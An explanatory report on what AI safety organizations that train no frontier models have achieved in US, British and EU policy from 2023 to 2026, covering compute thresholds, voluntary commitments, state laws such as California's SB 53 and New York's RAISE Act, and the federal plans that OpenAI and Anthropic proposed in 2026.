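# What AI safety organizations that build no models have won in policy

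## The organizations, the policies and the question

Since 2023, governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union have begun to make rules for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, usually called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They lobby on the rules, and so do many advocacy groups, think tanks, university groups and research institutes that train no frontier models but work on AI safety, meaning the prevention of severe harm from AI systems. These outside organizations have proposed bills, written studies that regulators use, helped draft official documents, and campaigned for and against legislation. Observers disagree about how much these organizations have achieved.

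"Frontier developer" also has a legal meaning. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this 2025 California law on safety disclosure applies to any entity that "trained or initiated the training" of a model using more than 10^26 computational operations. The law classes those with annual revenue above $500 million as large frontier developers.

### Who the outside organizations are

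In California, a bill's sponsor is an organization that proposes the bill and campaigns for it while a legislator carries it through the statehouse. SB 53 had three sponsors, which the advocacy group Encode AI (2025) named in a press release. They were Encode AI, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Their aims for the bill differed somewhat. The director of Economic Security California Action praised its plan for a public computing cluster, which has little to do with catastrophic risk, while the Secure AI Project's co-founder spoke of visibility into how developers keep their systems secure.

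Think tanks are less directly involved in individual bills. RAND, a large American research institute that has long done government work, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, in Oxford, publish analysis that officials can use or ignore. Campaign groups try to reach the public as well as officials. The best known in AI safety is the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It also grades developers on safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites the institute's 2025 finding that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities that could aid large-scale harm such as bioterrorism.

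Governments also appoint academics to do the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of the code's transparency group and also co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned. An appointed drafter can write the wording that a campaigner can only ask for. But the same person may do both. Bengio had publicly backed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and took up the European post shortly after the governor vetoed it.

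### Training compute

A rule for frontier models has to define them, and lawmakers have mostly done so by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, is a different quantity, but people often confuse the two. The CSIS comparison, for example, defines FLOPs as operations "per second".

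Heim and Koessler (2024) give a worked example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^26 operations, the figure in several American policies, would therefore take around 530,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips running at full speed for about a year. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so they would need more chips or more time.

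Compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, serves as a stand-in for danger mainly because nobody can measure the danger of a model that does not exist yet. The case for using it rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly and predictably as developers increase compute, data and model size. Lower error tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability can bring greater risk, but both of these links are looser than the one between compute and error. For example, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

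Compute also has practical advantages for a regulator. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out computing power can help verify it without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high compute threshold (the amount above which a legal duty applies) exempts universities and small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise argues that the burden is limited, because only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run and they do so once or twice a year.

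Compute thresholds have serious weaknesses, though. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and the law journal article cites estimates that the gain is worth a doubling of compute every nine months. If that rate held from October 2023, when the 10^26 figure first entered American policy, a model that needed 10^26 operations then would need roughly a twentieth of that by December 2026, which is below even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. Refinements after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, according to studies that Heim and Koessler cite. Developers can also improve results by having a model compute for longer when it answers a question, so *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting that computation as well.

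Even the number of models above a threshold is uncertain. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch AI has elsewhere identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI has to infer the compute, sometimes from a model's test scores.

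Heim and Koessler, who were both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept most of these objections and defend a limited use. In their view, regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter to choose which models to examine, and closer tests of each model should decide what its developer must do. The evidence seems to support no more than that. Winning a compute threshold therefore settles which developers must answer to a regulator, but not what they must do.

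### Voluntary commitments and safety frameworks

AI companies made voluntary safety commitments before governments passed laws. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House on July 21, 2023. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to report publicly on what the systems can and cannot do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The law set no penalty for breaking the commitments.

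*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

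Those scores measure what the companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments obliged them to publish anything, and a company that guards its weights well has some reason not to explain how. The zeros therefore do not prove neglect, but they do show that an outsider could not tell whether a company had neglected a commitment or kept its work private. The White House had set up no mechanism for finding out.

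A safety framework is a more specific document, in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its own models. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), each sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. For instance, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer must have particular protections in place before it goes further.

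These documents have since become the core of regulation. CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the EU code, a set of commitments that companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine called for a safety framework, its publication in some form, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. Encode AI advertised SB 53 as a bill that "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This evidence fits two interpretations. The sponsors may have turned promises that a company could drop into binding duties, or the developers may have already decided the substance, so that the sponsors won only what the industry was prepared to give.

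### The policies from 2023 to 2026

So far, Congress has passed no law on frontier AI and none that overrides, or pre-empts, state laws on the subject. The administration has tried other approaches over the past year, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces: an order that President Trump signed in December 2025, recommendations for legislation that the White House issued in March, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission put out for comment in July.

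California, New York and Illinois have gone further, with laws that center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The three laws are similar. New York amended its act in March 2026 to bring it into line with California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated. New York began registering developers in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

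| Date | Policy | What it does or would have done | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Eight safety promises by developers | Never withdrawn; no penalties | Wang and colleagues |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Developers report to the government on models above 10^26 operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |
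| November 2023 | British and American AI safety institutes | Government bodies that test frontier models | Both continue under new names, without the word "safety" | CSIS |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Twenty companies promise safety frameworks | Voluntary | CSIS |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Safety duties for developers and computing providers, including a shutdown capability | Governor Newsom vetoed it | CSIS |
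| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Details how developers can meet duties under the EU's AI Act | In use; signing is voluntary, the Act is binding | CSIS |
| July 2025 | Moratorium on state AI laws | A ten-year block on state regulation | The Senate struck it from a budget bill, 99–1 | Dunne |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 | Chip Dispatch |
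| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | A federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court | In effect | Broadband Breakfast |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | Developers must register by January 1, 2027 | Chip Dispatch |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus compulsory independent audits | Starts in 2027 | Dunne; Chip Dispatch |
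| 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | A federal standard that overrides some state duties on developers | Pending; sponsors are rewriting it to spare stronger state laws | Broadband Breakfast |

### What counts as a win

What can an organization win in policy without building models? The answer could help people and donors who worry about severe risks from AI decide where to put their effort. Some think governments listen mainly to those with their own frontier models. Others point to the outside organizations involved in nearly every row of the table above.

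An organization's involvement in a policy is weak evidence that it influenced the outcome, and so is getting what it asked for. Political scientists use the term preference attainment for how closely a final policy matches an organization's request, whatever the reason for the match. Counterfactual influence is the difference between the policy a government adopted and the one it would have adopted without the organization.

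Suppose a small institute asks a state to make developers report accidents within ten days, and the state passes a ten-day rule. The institute's preference attainment is complete because the law matches its request. But if the senator's staff had copied the ten days from an old rule on chemical spills months before the institute wrote to them, the law would have been the same without the institute, and its counterfactual influence would be zero. Suppose instead that the institute asks for two days, the staff had planned no deadline until it asked, and the final law allows thirty. The law is then a poor match for the institute's request, but the institute still had a real effect on it.

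Comparing what an organization asked for with what a policy says is enough to measure attainment. Showing influence requires evidence of what would have happened without the organization, such as earlier drafts, dates, or the drafters' later accounts of their reasons. The cases here are harder than most because the same people have been in the same conversations for three years, which makes it difficult to tell who originated an idea. CSIS attributes the similarity between American and European rules to parallel processes that influenced each other and involved many of the same academics, civil society groups and developers.

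An organization can influence policy at four stages: the idea, the text, adoption and enforcement. It supplies an idea when it gets a device such as a compute threshold into circulation before any government has taken it up. Legislators tend to narrow ideas when they write the text. To meet objections to California's SB 53, for example, they dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an Assembly committee analysis.

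Adoption covers votes and signatures, and stopping a measure counts as much as passing one. In a press release, Encode AI described itself as instrumental in rallying opposition to the moratorium on state laws, through five open letters that represented more than 150 organizations. It may well have been, but it has an interest in claiming credit, and a 99–1 vote is hard to attribute to any single campaign.

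Enforcement comes last and gets the least attention. New York's attorney general did not announce a unit to enforce the RAISE Act until November 17, 2026, six weeks before the registration deadline (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Without officials to enforce it, a statute would leave outsiders in about the same position as the White House commitments did, with only what the companies chose to publish.

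## The view that outside organizations can win policy without building models

The people who run and fund outside organizations make the most confident case for them. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, later one of SB 53's three sponsors, at fifteen. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, she said Encode had helped pass the California and New York laws and, so far, hold off federal pre-emption. Her rule for working under uncertainty was "if you do everything, you will win." Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) called the signing the end of "a multi-year campaign of advocacy for AI safety" led by the bill's senator and its three sponsors.

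Funders are more careful in their claims. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, supplies a large share of the philanthropic money for AI safety. In its review of 2023, it wrote that its grantees "contributed to" that year's British AI summit and American executive order, and that its own part in the year's events was "sometimes modest". Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists the grantmaker's biggest wins over a decade, including two housing measures that its grantees got passed, one in California and one in New York. For AI, it claims credit for starting a research field but names no law. The grantmaker would presumably have claimed an AI law too if it thought the case was as clear, though it may also have considered AI a more delicate subject.

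### Text that is ready before the opening

Governments often act on a new technology after an event alarms them, and then have little time to design rules from scratch. An organization that has already worked out a rule can give it to them.

In April 2023, six months before the executive order, Luke Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a list of measures that he thought would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He directed AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board. The measures included licenses for developing frontier models, security requirements, testing by independent auditors, incident reporting and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. Experts had begun drafting the details, but to his knowledge none of the measures had been worked out fully enough for a government to adopt immediately. The same year, the Centre for the Governance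 of AI (GovAI) answered a White House request for advice. Its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that developers report training runs above a certain threshold and that computing providers check the identity of very large customers.

Incident reporting is now law in three states, and Illinois has added independent audits. No state requires a license to develop a frontier model. Muehlhauser said that none of the ideas on his list was original to him, so the list is good evidence that they were circulating early, but not of where they came from.

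A failed bill can also become the basis for a later one. Revanur argues that SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, made SB 53 possible, because the fight over it led him to appoint the expert group whose report shaped the second bill. The sponsors could then present SB 53 as the advice of the governor's own experts. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, made this case in a July 2025 press release from Encode, saying that the report had called for transparency and that SB 53 "ensures exactly that".

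Sponsors in California also have unusual access, since they can sit in on negotiations over a bill's wording. SB 53 gives employees a secure channel for warning the state about risks from models that a developer uses internally and has not released. Revanur's most specific claim is that industry wanted this provision removed and that it survived primarily because Encode negotiated hard. She was present at the negotiations, but she is also an interested party.

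### Evidence for officials

An organization can acquire technical knowledge that a government needs without training a frontier model. Coefficient Giving says in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that national AI safety institutes have adopted two sets of tests it funded, Cybench for hacking ability and LAB-Bench for biology. It also funds Epoch AI, whose data on computing trends the British government has cited. Think tanks such as RAND testify before legislatures.

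Written comments are easier to measure. American agencies must generally invite them before making a rule, and often ask for them when only gathering information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington, examines what commenters cited. The researchers collected 40 federal dockets (the public files on a proposed rule or a request for information) that dealt closely with AI and led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets held 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed those shorter than two pages and near-identical copies from mass campaigns.

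They used a language model to extract the citations, checked its accuracy against 101 comments they had labeled by hand, and sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Longer comments have more citations, so the researchers compared groups at equal comment length. They estimate that a comment of typical length has about four citations if it comes from a business and about nine if it comes from a civil society organization. The table gives each group's citations as a multiple of the number for businesses.

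| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6 (not significant) | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Civil society organizations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 (not significant) |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (not significant) | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

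According to the paper's abstract, universities, government bodies and civil society cited significantly more research and legal sources than business did. This is right for research, but only civil society and trade associations clearly exceeded business in legal sources. Because trade associations usually speak for companies, industry as a whole cites more law to regulators than the companies' own comments suggest.

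Tran and colleagues conclude that civil society organizations act as "honest brokers", a term from science policy for experts who widen the choices before an official, while companies advocate for one choice. Their data do not support this well. They did not record which policy a comment favored, and they themselves describe civil society groups as drawing on whatever sources support their position. Commenters also often cited their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, of whom 13 were civil society organizations, the largest group.

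The study also cannot show that the evidence had any effect. Many of the dockets never led to a regulation, so the researchers had no outcome to compare the comments with. The earlier research they review is mixed. In one survey, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Alexander Love, who examined 854 federal rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies seem to cite comments partly to protect a rule in court. Other studies have found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, and a company that can lobby an official in person may not need to cite much evidence in its comments. The civil society category also covers nonprofits of every kind, few of which work mainly on catastrophic risk. Finally, the study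 concerns federal agencies, whereas the laws that outside organizations most often claim credit for are state laws.

### People in government and allies outside it

Officials who understand frontier models are scarce, and outside organizations train some of them. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, describe fellowships that prepare people for jobs in government offices, nonprofits and AI companies. The best-known program that Coefficient Giving supports is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. It began as a student side project with five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some work at government institutes, but many others work at AI companies.

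People also move from government to advocacy groups. Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, once worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee. He then helped shape SB 1047 at another advocacy group, as 80,000 Hours reported in 2024, and later became a central figure in the SB 53 campaign. Careers like his may explain how small organizations write text that legislators can use. They are weaker evidence that former colleagues inside government do what an organization wants, because people who leave an organization for government no longer work for it.

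To gain political weight, these organizations recruit groups that legislators already listen to. Encode helped bring labor unions and Hollywood actors behind SB 1047. According to Revanur, the alliance against pre-emption also includes conservative family groups, Nashville singers who fear voice cloning, and mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths. One of her colleagues runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies. SB 53 had the support of TechEquity Action, a technology advocacy group named in the California Assembly analysis, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's online safety. In a California State Senate press release, Common Sense Media's head of AI welcomed SB 53 as "a triumph for transparency and trust."

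Allies often want a bill to include a provision of their own. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, credits a progressive economic group with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that later went into SB 53 as well. Including the cluster gave the group a reason to campaign for the whole bill.

Revanur concedes that people with different aims unite more easily against a common enemy than behind a common proposal. So an alliance this broad is better suited to blocking a federal override than to agreeing on what a federal law should contain.

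### Asking for more than developers would accept

An advocacy group can ask for whatever rules it thinks the risk requires because, unlike a developer, it doesn't have to follow them. Less than two months after the governor signed SB 53, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pressed for more, citing the California experts' own view that transparency alone is not enough. Nick Beckstead, who heads the Secure AI Project, wants compulsory minimum standards and compulsory safety testing before a model goes on the market, and gave these as reasons for backing Steyer in the Tom Steyer campaign's *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*. Encode wants a federal law that goes beyond even the Illinois one.

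Demands like these can move the debate, but Revanur says a more modest method has been "incredibly effective." Advocates find something that a couple of developers already do voluntarily and get it written into law for the whole industry. She suspects that SB 1047 may have done some harm by being too aggressive too soon, and says that the word "liability" alone provoked opposition. On this evidence, outside organizations' freedom to ask for more has been most useful for setting the next goal, while the laws themselves have stayed close to existing practice. Revanur still thinks these laws matter, mainly because states are building the capacity to regulate, which they could use quickly if the danger grew.

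Organizations without a product still have relationships to protect. While Encode was campaigning for SB 53, OpenAI served Calvin with a subpoena at his home. Encode protested publicly, but Revanur also said in a conciliatory statement that OpenAI wanted to be "a force for good". She later explained that Encode would meet the company's lobbyists in every state where it worked, and wanted to be able to cooperate with them.

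Outside organizations also depend on donors. The Center for AI Policy was set up to persuade Congress to pass strong safety legislation. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it would have to close within 30 days unless it found new money. Coefficient Giving argues that policy groups need donors who suit their politics, because a group's funders affect who will listen to it.

### Turning public opinion into votes

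Advocates often say that the public is on their side. Michael Kleinman (2025), in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute that large majorities in both American parties want safeguards, and that 82% of Republicans agree there should be limits on what AI may do. Such a broad statement is easy to agree with, because almost any rule would satisfy it, including one that every developer already supports. Agreement also does not show whether a voter would change sides over the issue.

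Revanur is skeptical of that last point. In May 2026 she called AI the fastest-growing issue in American politics but did not expect it to decide many votes in that year's midterm elections. She thought it mattered more to candidates, who were using it to stand out in crowded primaries. Encode started with high school and college volunteers who called their members of Congress, but it gave up that approach because the calls seldom produced results worth the effort.

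Outside organizations now aim campaigns at individual legislators. Encode describes one in which a coalition gathered more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters asking Representative Lori Trahan not to cosponsor a bill that would pre-empt state laws. That many signatures may matter to an undecided politician, though the number is small nationally.

### What the view predicts

If outside organizations can win policy without building models, some rules should appear in a dated draft or paper from one of these organizations before any developer or government took them up. Some of those rules should also have become law while frontier developers still opposed them. The second prediction is harder to meet, because legislators might often borrow ideas from outsiders but enact only those that the companies can accept.

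Some wins do not test this view. Encode counts among its achievements a provision in a federal defense act for 2025 that made it official policy that launching a nuclear weapon always requires positive action by the president. If Encode's account is right, the provision came from an outside organization, but AI developers had little to lose from it.

Independent audits are a better test, though people can read the result either way. SB 53's sponsors wanted them but had to give them up while OpenAI opposed them. Illinois required them in 2026 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Revanur attributes OpenAI's shift to pressure from its employees and civil society, and to the failure of its earlier hard line, so she sees the episode as evidence that outsiders can change a developer's position. A skeptic would reply that audit requirements passed only once OpenAI supported them.

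## The view that policy influence depends on frontier developers

Two groups with little else in common think frontier developers largely determine what AI policy can achieve. One wants companies that care about safety to build frontier models, because building them brings influence over the rules. The other distrusts the companies and thinks governments adopt only what developers already do or will accept, so an outside organization can at best turn a company's voluntary promise into law.

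### The argument for building

Anthropic is the main advocate of this view and the main example of a developer that claims this kind of influence. In *Policy*, a statement on its website, the company claims a "front-row seat" to the technology but adds that industry alone should not govern it.

Anthropic's fullest account of how building models leads to policy influence concerns its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023. When it released a third version, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had originally hoped rivals would copy the policy in a "race to the top" and that the resulting standards might "inform AI laws". It had also hoped that when a model crossed one of the policy's capability thresholds, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act.

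Rivals copied Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that eleven companies have followed Anthropic. GovAI considers these frameworks a foundation for regulation around the world. Anthropic likewise says the principles behind them helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code.

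A developer can also show that a rule is practical. Since May 2025 Anthropic has run stricter safeguards on some models, including software that screens users' requests and the models' answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. It reports that the cost was reasonable. A legislator who hears from industry that such a rule is impossible has more reason to believe a company that already follows it than a think tank that argues it would be affordable. Anthropic has also asked for laws that require what it already does. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI* (2025), it argued that a legal duty to publish safety frameworks would make existing good practice standard and stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models become more powerful.

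Evidence from a developer's own models is the hardest thing for outsiders to match. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that most policymakers were hard to convince while AI looked like an ordinary consumer product. He thinks recent evidence has changed this, above all Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Such a model would have alarmed governments whoever had built it, so the episode supports safety-minded companies building models only if another developer would have been less open about the danger, which is plausible. Anton Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, points out that developers may come to use their most capable models only internally, in which case a company willing to raise the alarm "could make all the difference".

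Anthropic's assessment of its influence is mixed. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but does not prove that it is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models appear before the results do. Anthropic therefore had a weaker case to take to governments than it had expected. It also concedes that discussion of safety has "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

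Anthropic supplied the working example, but an outside organization helped develop the idea behind the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer recalls working in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models but trains none, to "develop and pitch the basic idea".

### The codification argument

When the expert group appointed by California's governor published its draft report, Anthropic welcomed it and said that many of the recommendations "already reflect industry best practices", giving its own scaling policy as an example. Critics of corporate influence see this overlap as a sign that developers have set the limits of what governments will consider.

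Policy influence may depend on frontier developers partly because officials need expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, argues that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 anonymous interviews with people who work on AI policy about how companies exert influence in the United States. The interviews, one of them with a group, took place in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways to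 influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13, and influence on academic research in 10. In nine, interviewees described companies controlling information, for instance by withholding details of how they trained a model. An executive at an American think tank worried that announcements like Anthropic's scaling policy in effect set the agenda for regulation. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because compliance then costs it little while competitors have to catch up.

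These are informed opinions, and the study does not trace a particular rule to a particular company. The list may have prompted some of the answers, and the developers had no chance to give their own account. Most interviewees did not think American policy was already subject to regulatory capture, in which industry influence leads government to put private interests above the public's. They worried mainly that capture could produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on the more familiar accusation that companies use regulation to hold back competitors.

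Private access probably matters more than formal submissions. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. By contrast, Tran and colleagues found little evidence that public comments alone let companies control the information that reaches regulators.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) explain how safety research can help companies avoid binding rules. Much of their argument concerns evaluations, the tests developers use to decide whether a model has become dangerous. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support their own safety frameworks, but too new to be the basis for strict laws. For example, Amodei wrote in a 2024 letter on SB 1047 that the immaturity of the field was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments then work on improving the tests, which gives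 the voluntary frameworks more authority and delays legislation.

Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations are useless. Their evidence is mostly what companies have said and paid for, so it is better evidence that companies had a motive and an opportunity to shape policy than that they succeeded. Amodei's caution about regulation in 2024 may also have been right. In his later essay he defends it by arguing that early rules could have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers, and he now calls for binding rules. Since Yew and Judge's paper appeared, state laws have made safety frameworks compulsory, so it is hard to say that regulation was successfully diverted into voluntary standards. A critic can still object that each developer writes the framework by which the state will judge it.

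*Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, compares how companies behave in different settings. It treats the testing agreements that the American AI safety institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 as a sign that government was regulating "in lockstep" with industry expertise. By contrast, much of the industry fought SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review on a narrow class of models. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, a team from four universities found 27 established patterns of corporate capture in news articles around major AI events. This catalog of methods does not show how often they succeed.

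### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in 2026

In June 2026 both companies published plans for federal law, eight days apart. Federal policymakers were already looking for an approach. The White House had just issued an executive order on frontier AI, and two members of Congress had released a draft bill.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is based on what the company calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add to them, and then pre-empt state laws on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, would evaluate the most capable models before release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also calls for outside testing, and would let the government stop a release. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration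 treats aircraft.

| Issue | OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models, with no threshold stated | Developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits, and a CAISI evaluation before release once CAISI has the capacity | An independent evaluator publishes a review of the developer's risk report |
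| Power to stop a release | None, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline | Several options, including a ban on new releases until the developer corrects a violation |
| State laws | Congress overrides those on the same frontier risks | Congress overrides them only if federal law is at least as strict as the plan's strongest measures, and then narrowly |
| Liability | No blanket protection for developers | Following the federal rules gives no immunity under state law |

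Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. So a developer can also ask for more than officials plan to do. Axios also expected critics to accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, provision by provision in a paper of the same title (Khan, 2026). Khan found that the plan does not define "severe risk", although its duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. It does not define "critical safety incident" either. In 2022 Congress ordered companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later officials still had not settled on a definition of what to report. OpenAI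 gives priority to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, but there is no agreed way to measure it. There are also few qualified auditors, and the plan does not set a standard of care for deciding when a developer is liable.

Khan's main worry is that Congress could pre-empt state laws quickly, while the tests and auditors that would replace them might take years to develop. In the meantime, developers could face no working state or federal rules.

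Anthropic's plan, which Khan left for a later review, is more specific on some of these points. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident and takes its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53. But it leaves lawmakers to decide how to qualify evaluators and whether the agency could act directly or would have to go to court.

Whoever fills these gaps will strongly influence what the law requires. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements with the developers. Khan warns that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime."

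The plans are good evidence that developers can set an agenda, but much of the plans' content came from laws that outside organizations had campaigned for. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), presented the three state laws as part of reverse federalism. California had enacted its law about eight months before OpenAI published the plan.

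### When a developer's influence weakens the rules

A company that takes part in policy discussions can argue for weaker regulation as well as stronger. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it, so the evaluation would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation much less in private than they do in public.

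A dispute in June 2026 shows why officials may need a developer even while in conflict with it. Within days of Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Less than a week later, Politico reported that the White House and Anthropic were discussing how to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. Awesome Capital's *WH, Anthropic said to draft AI security standards* (2026), a blog post summarizing that report, adds that Anthropic wanted the restrictions lifted. The company therefore had a direct commercial interest in the strictness of a standard it was helping to design.

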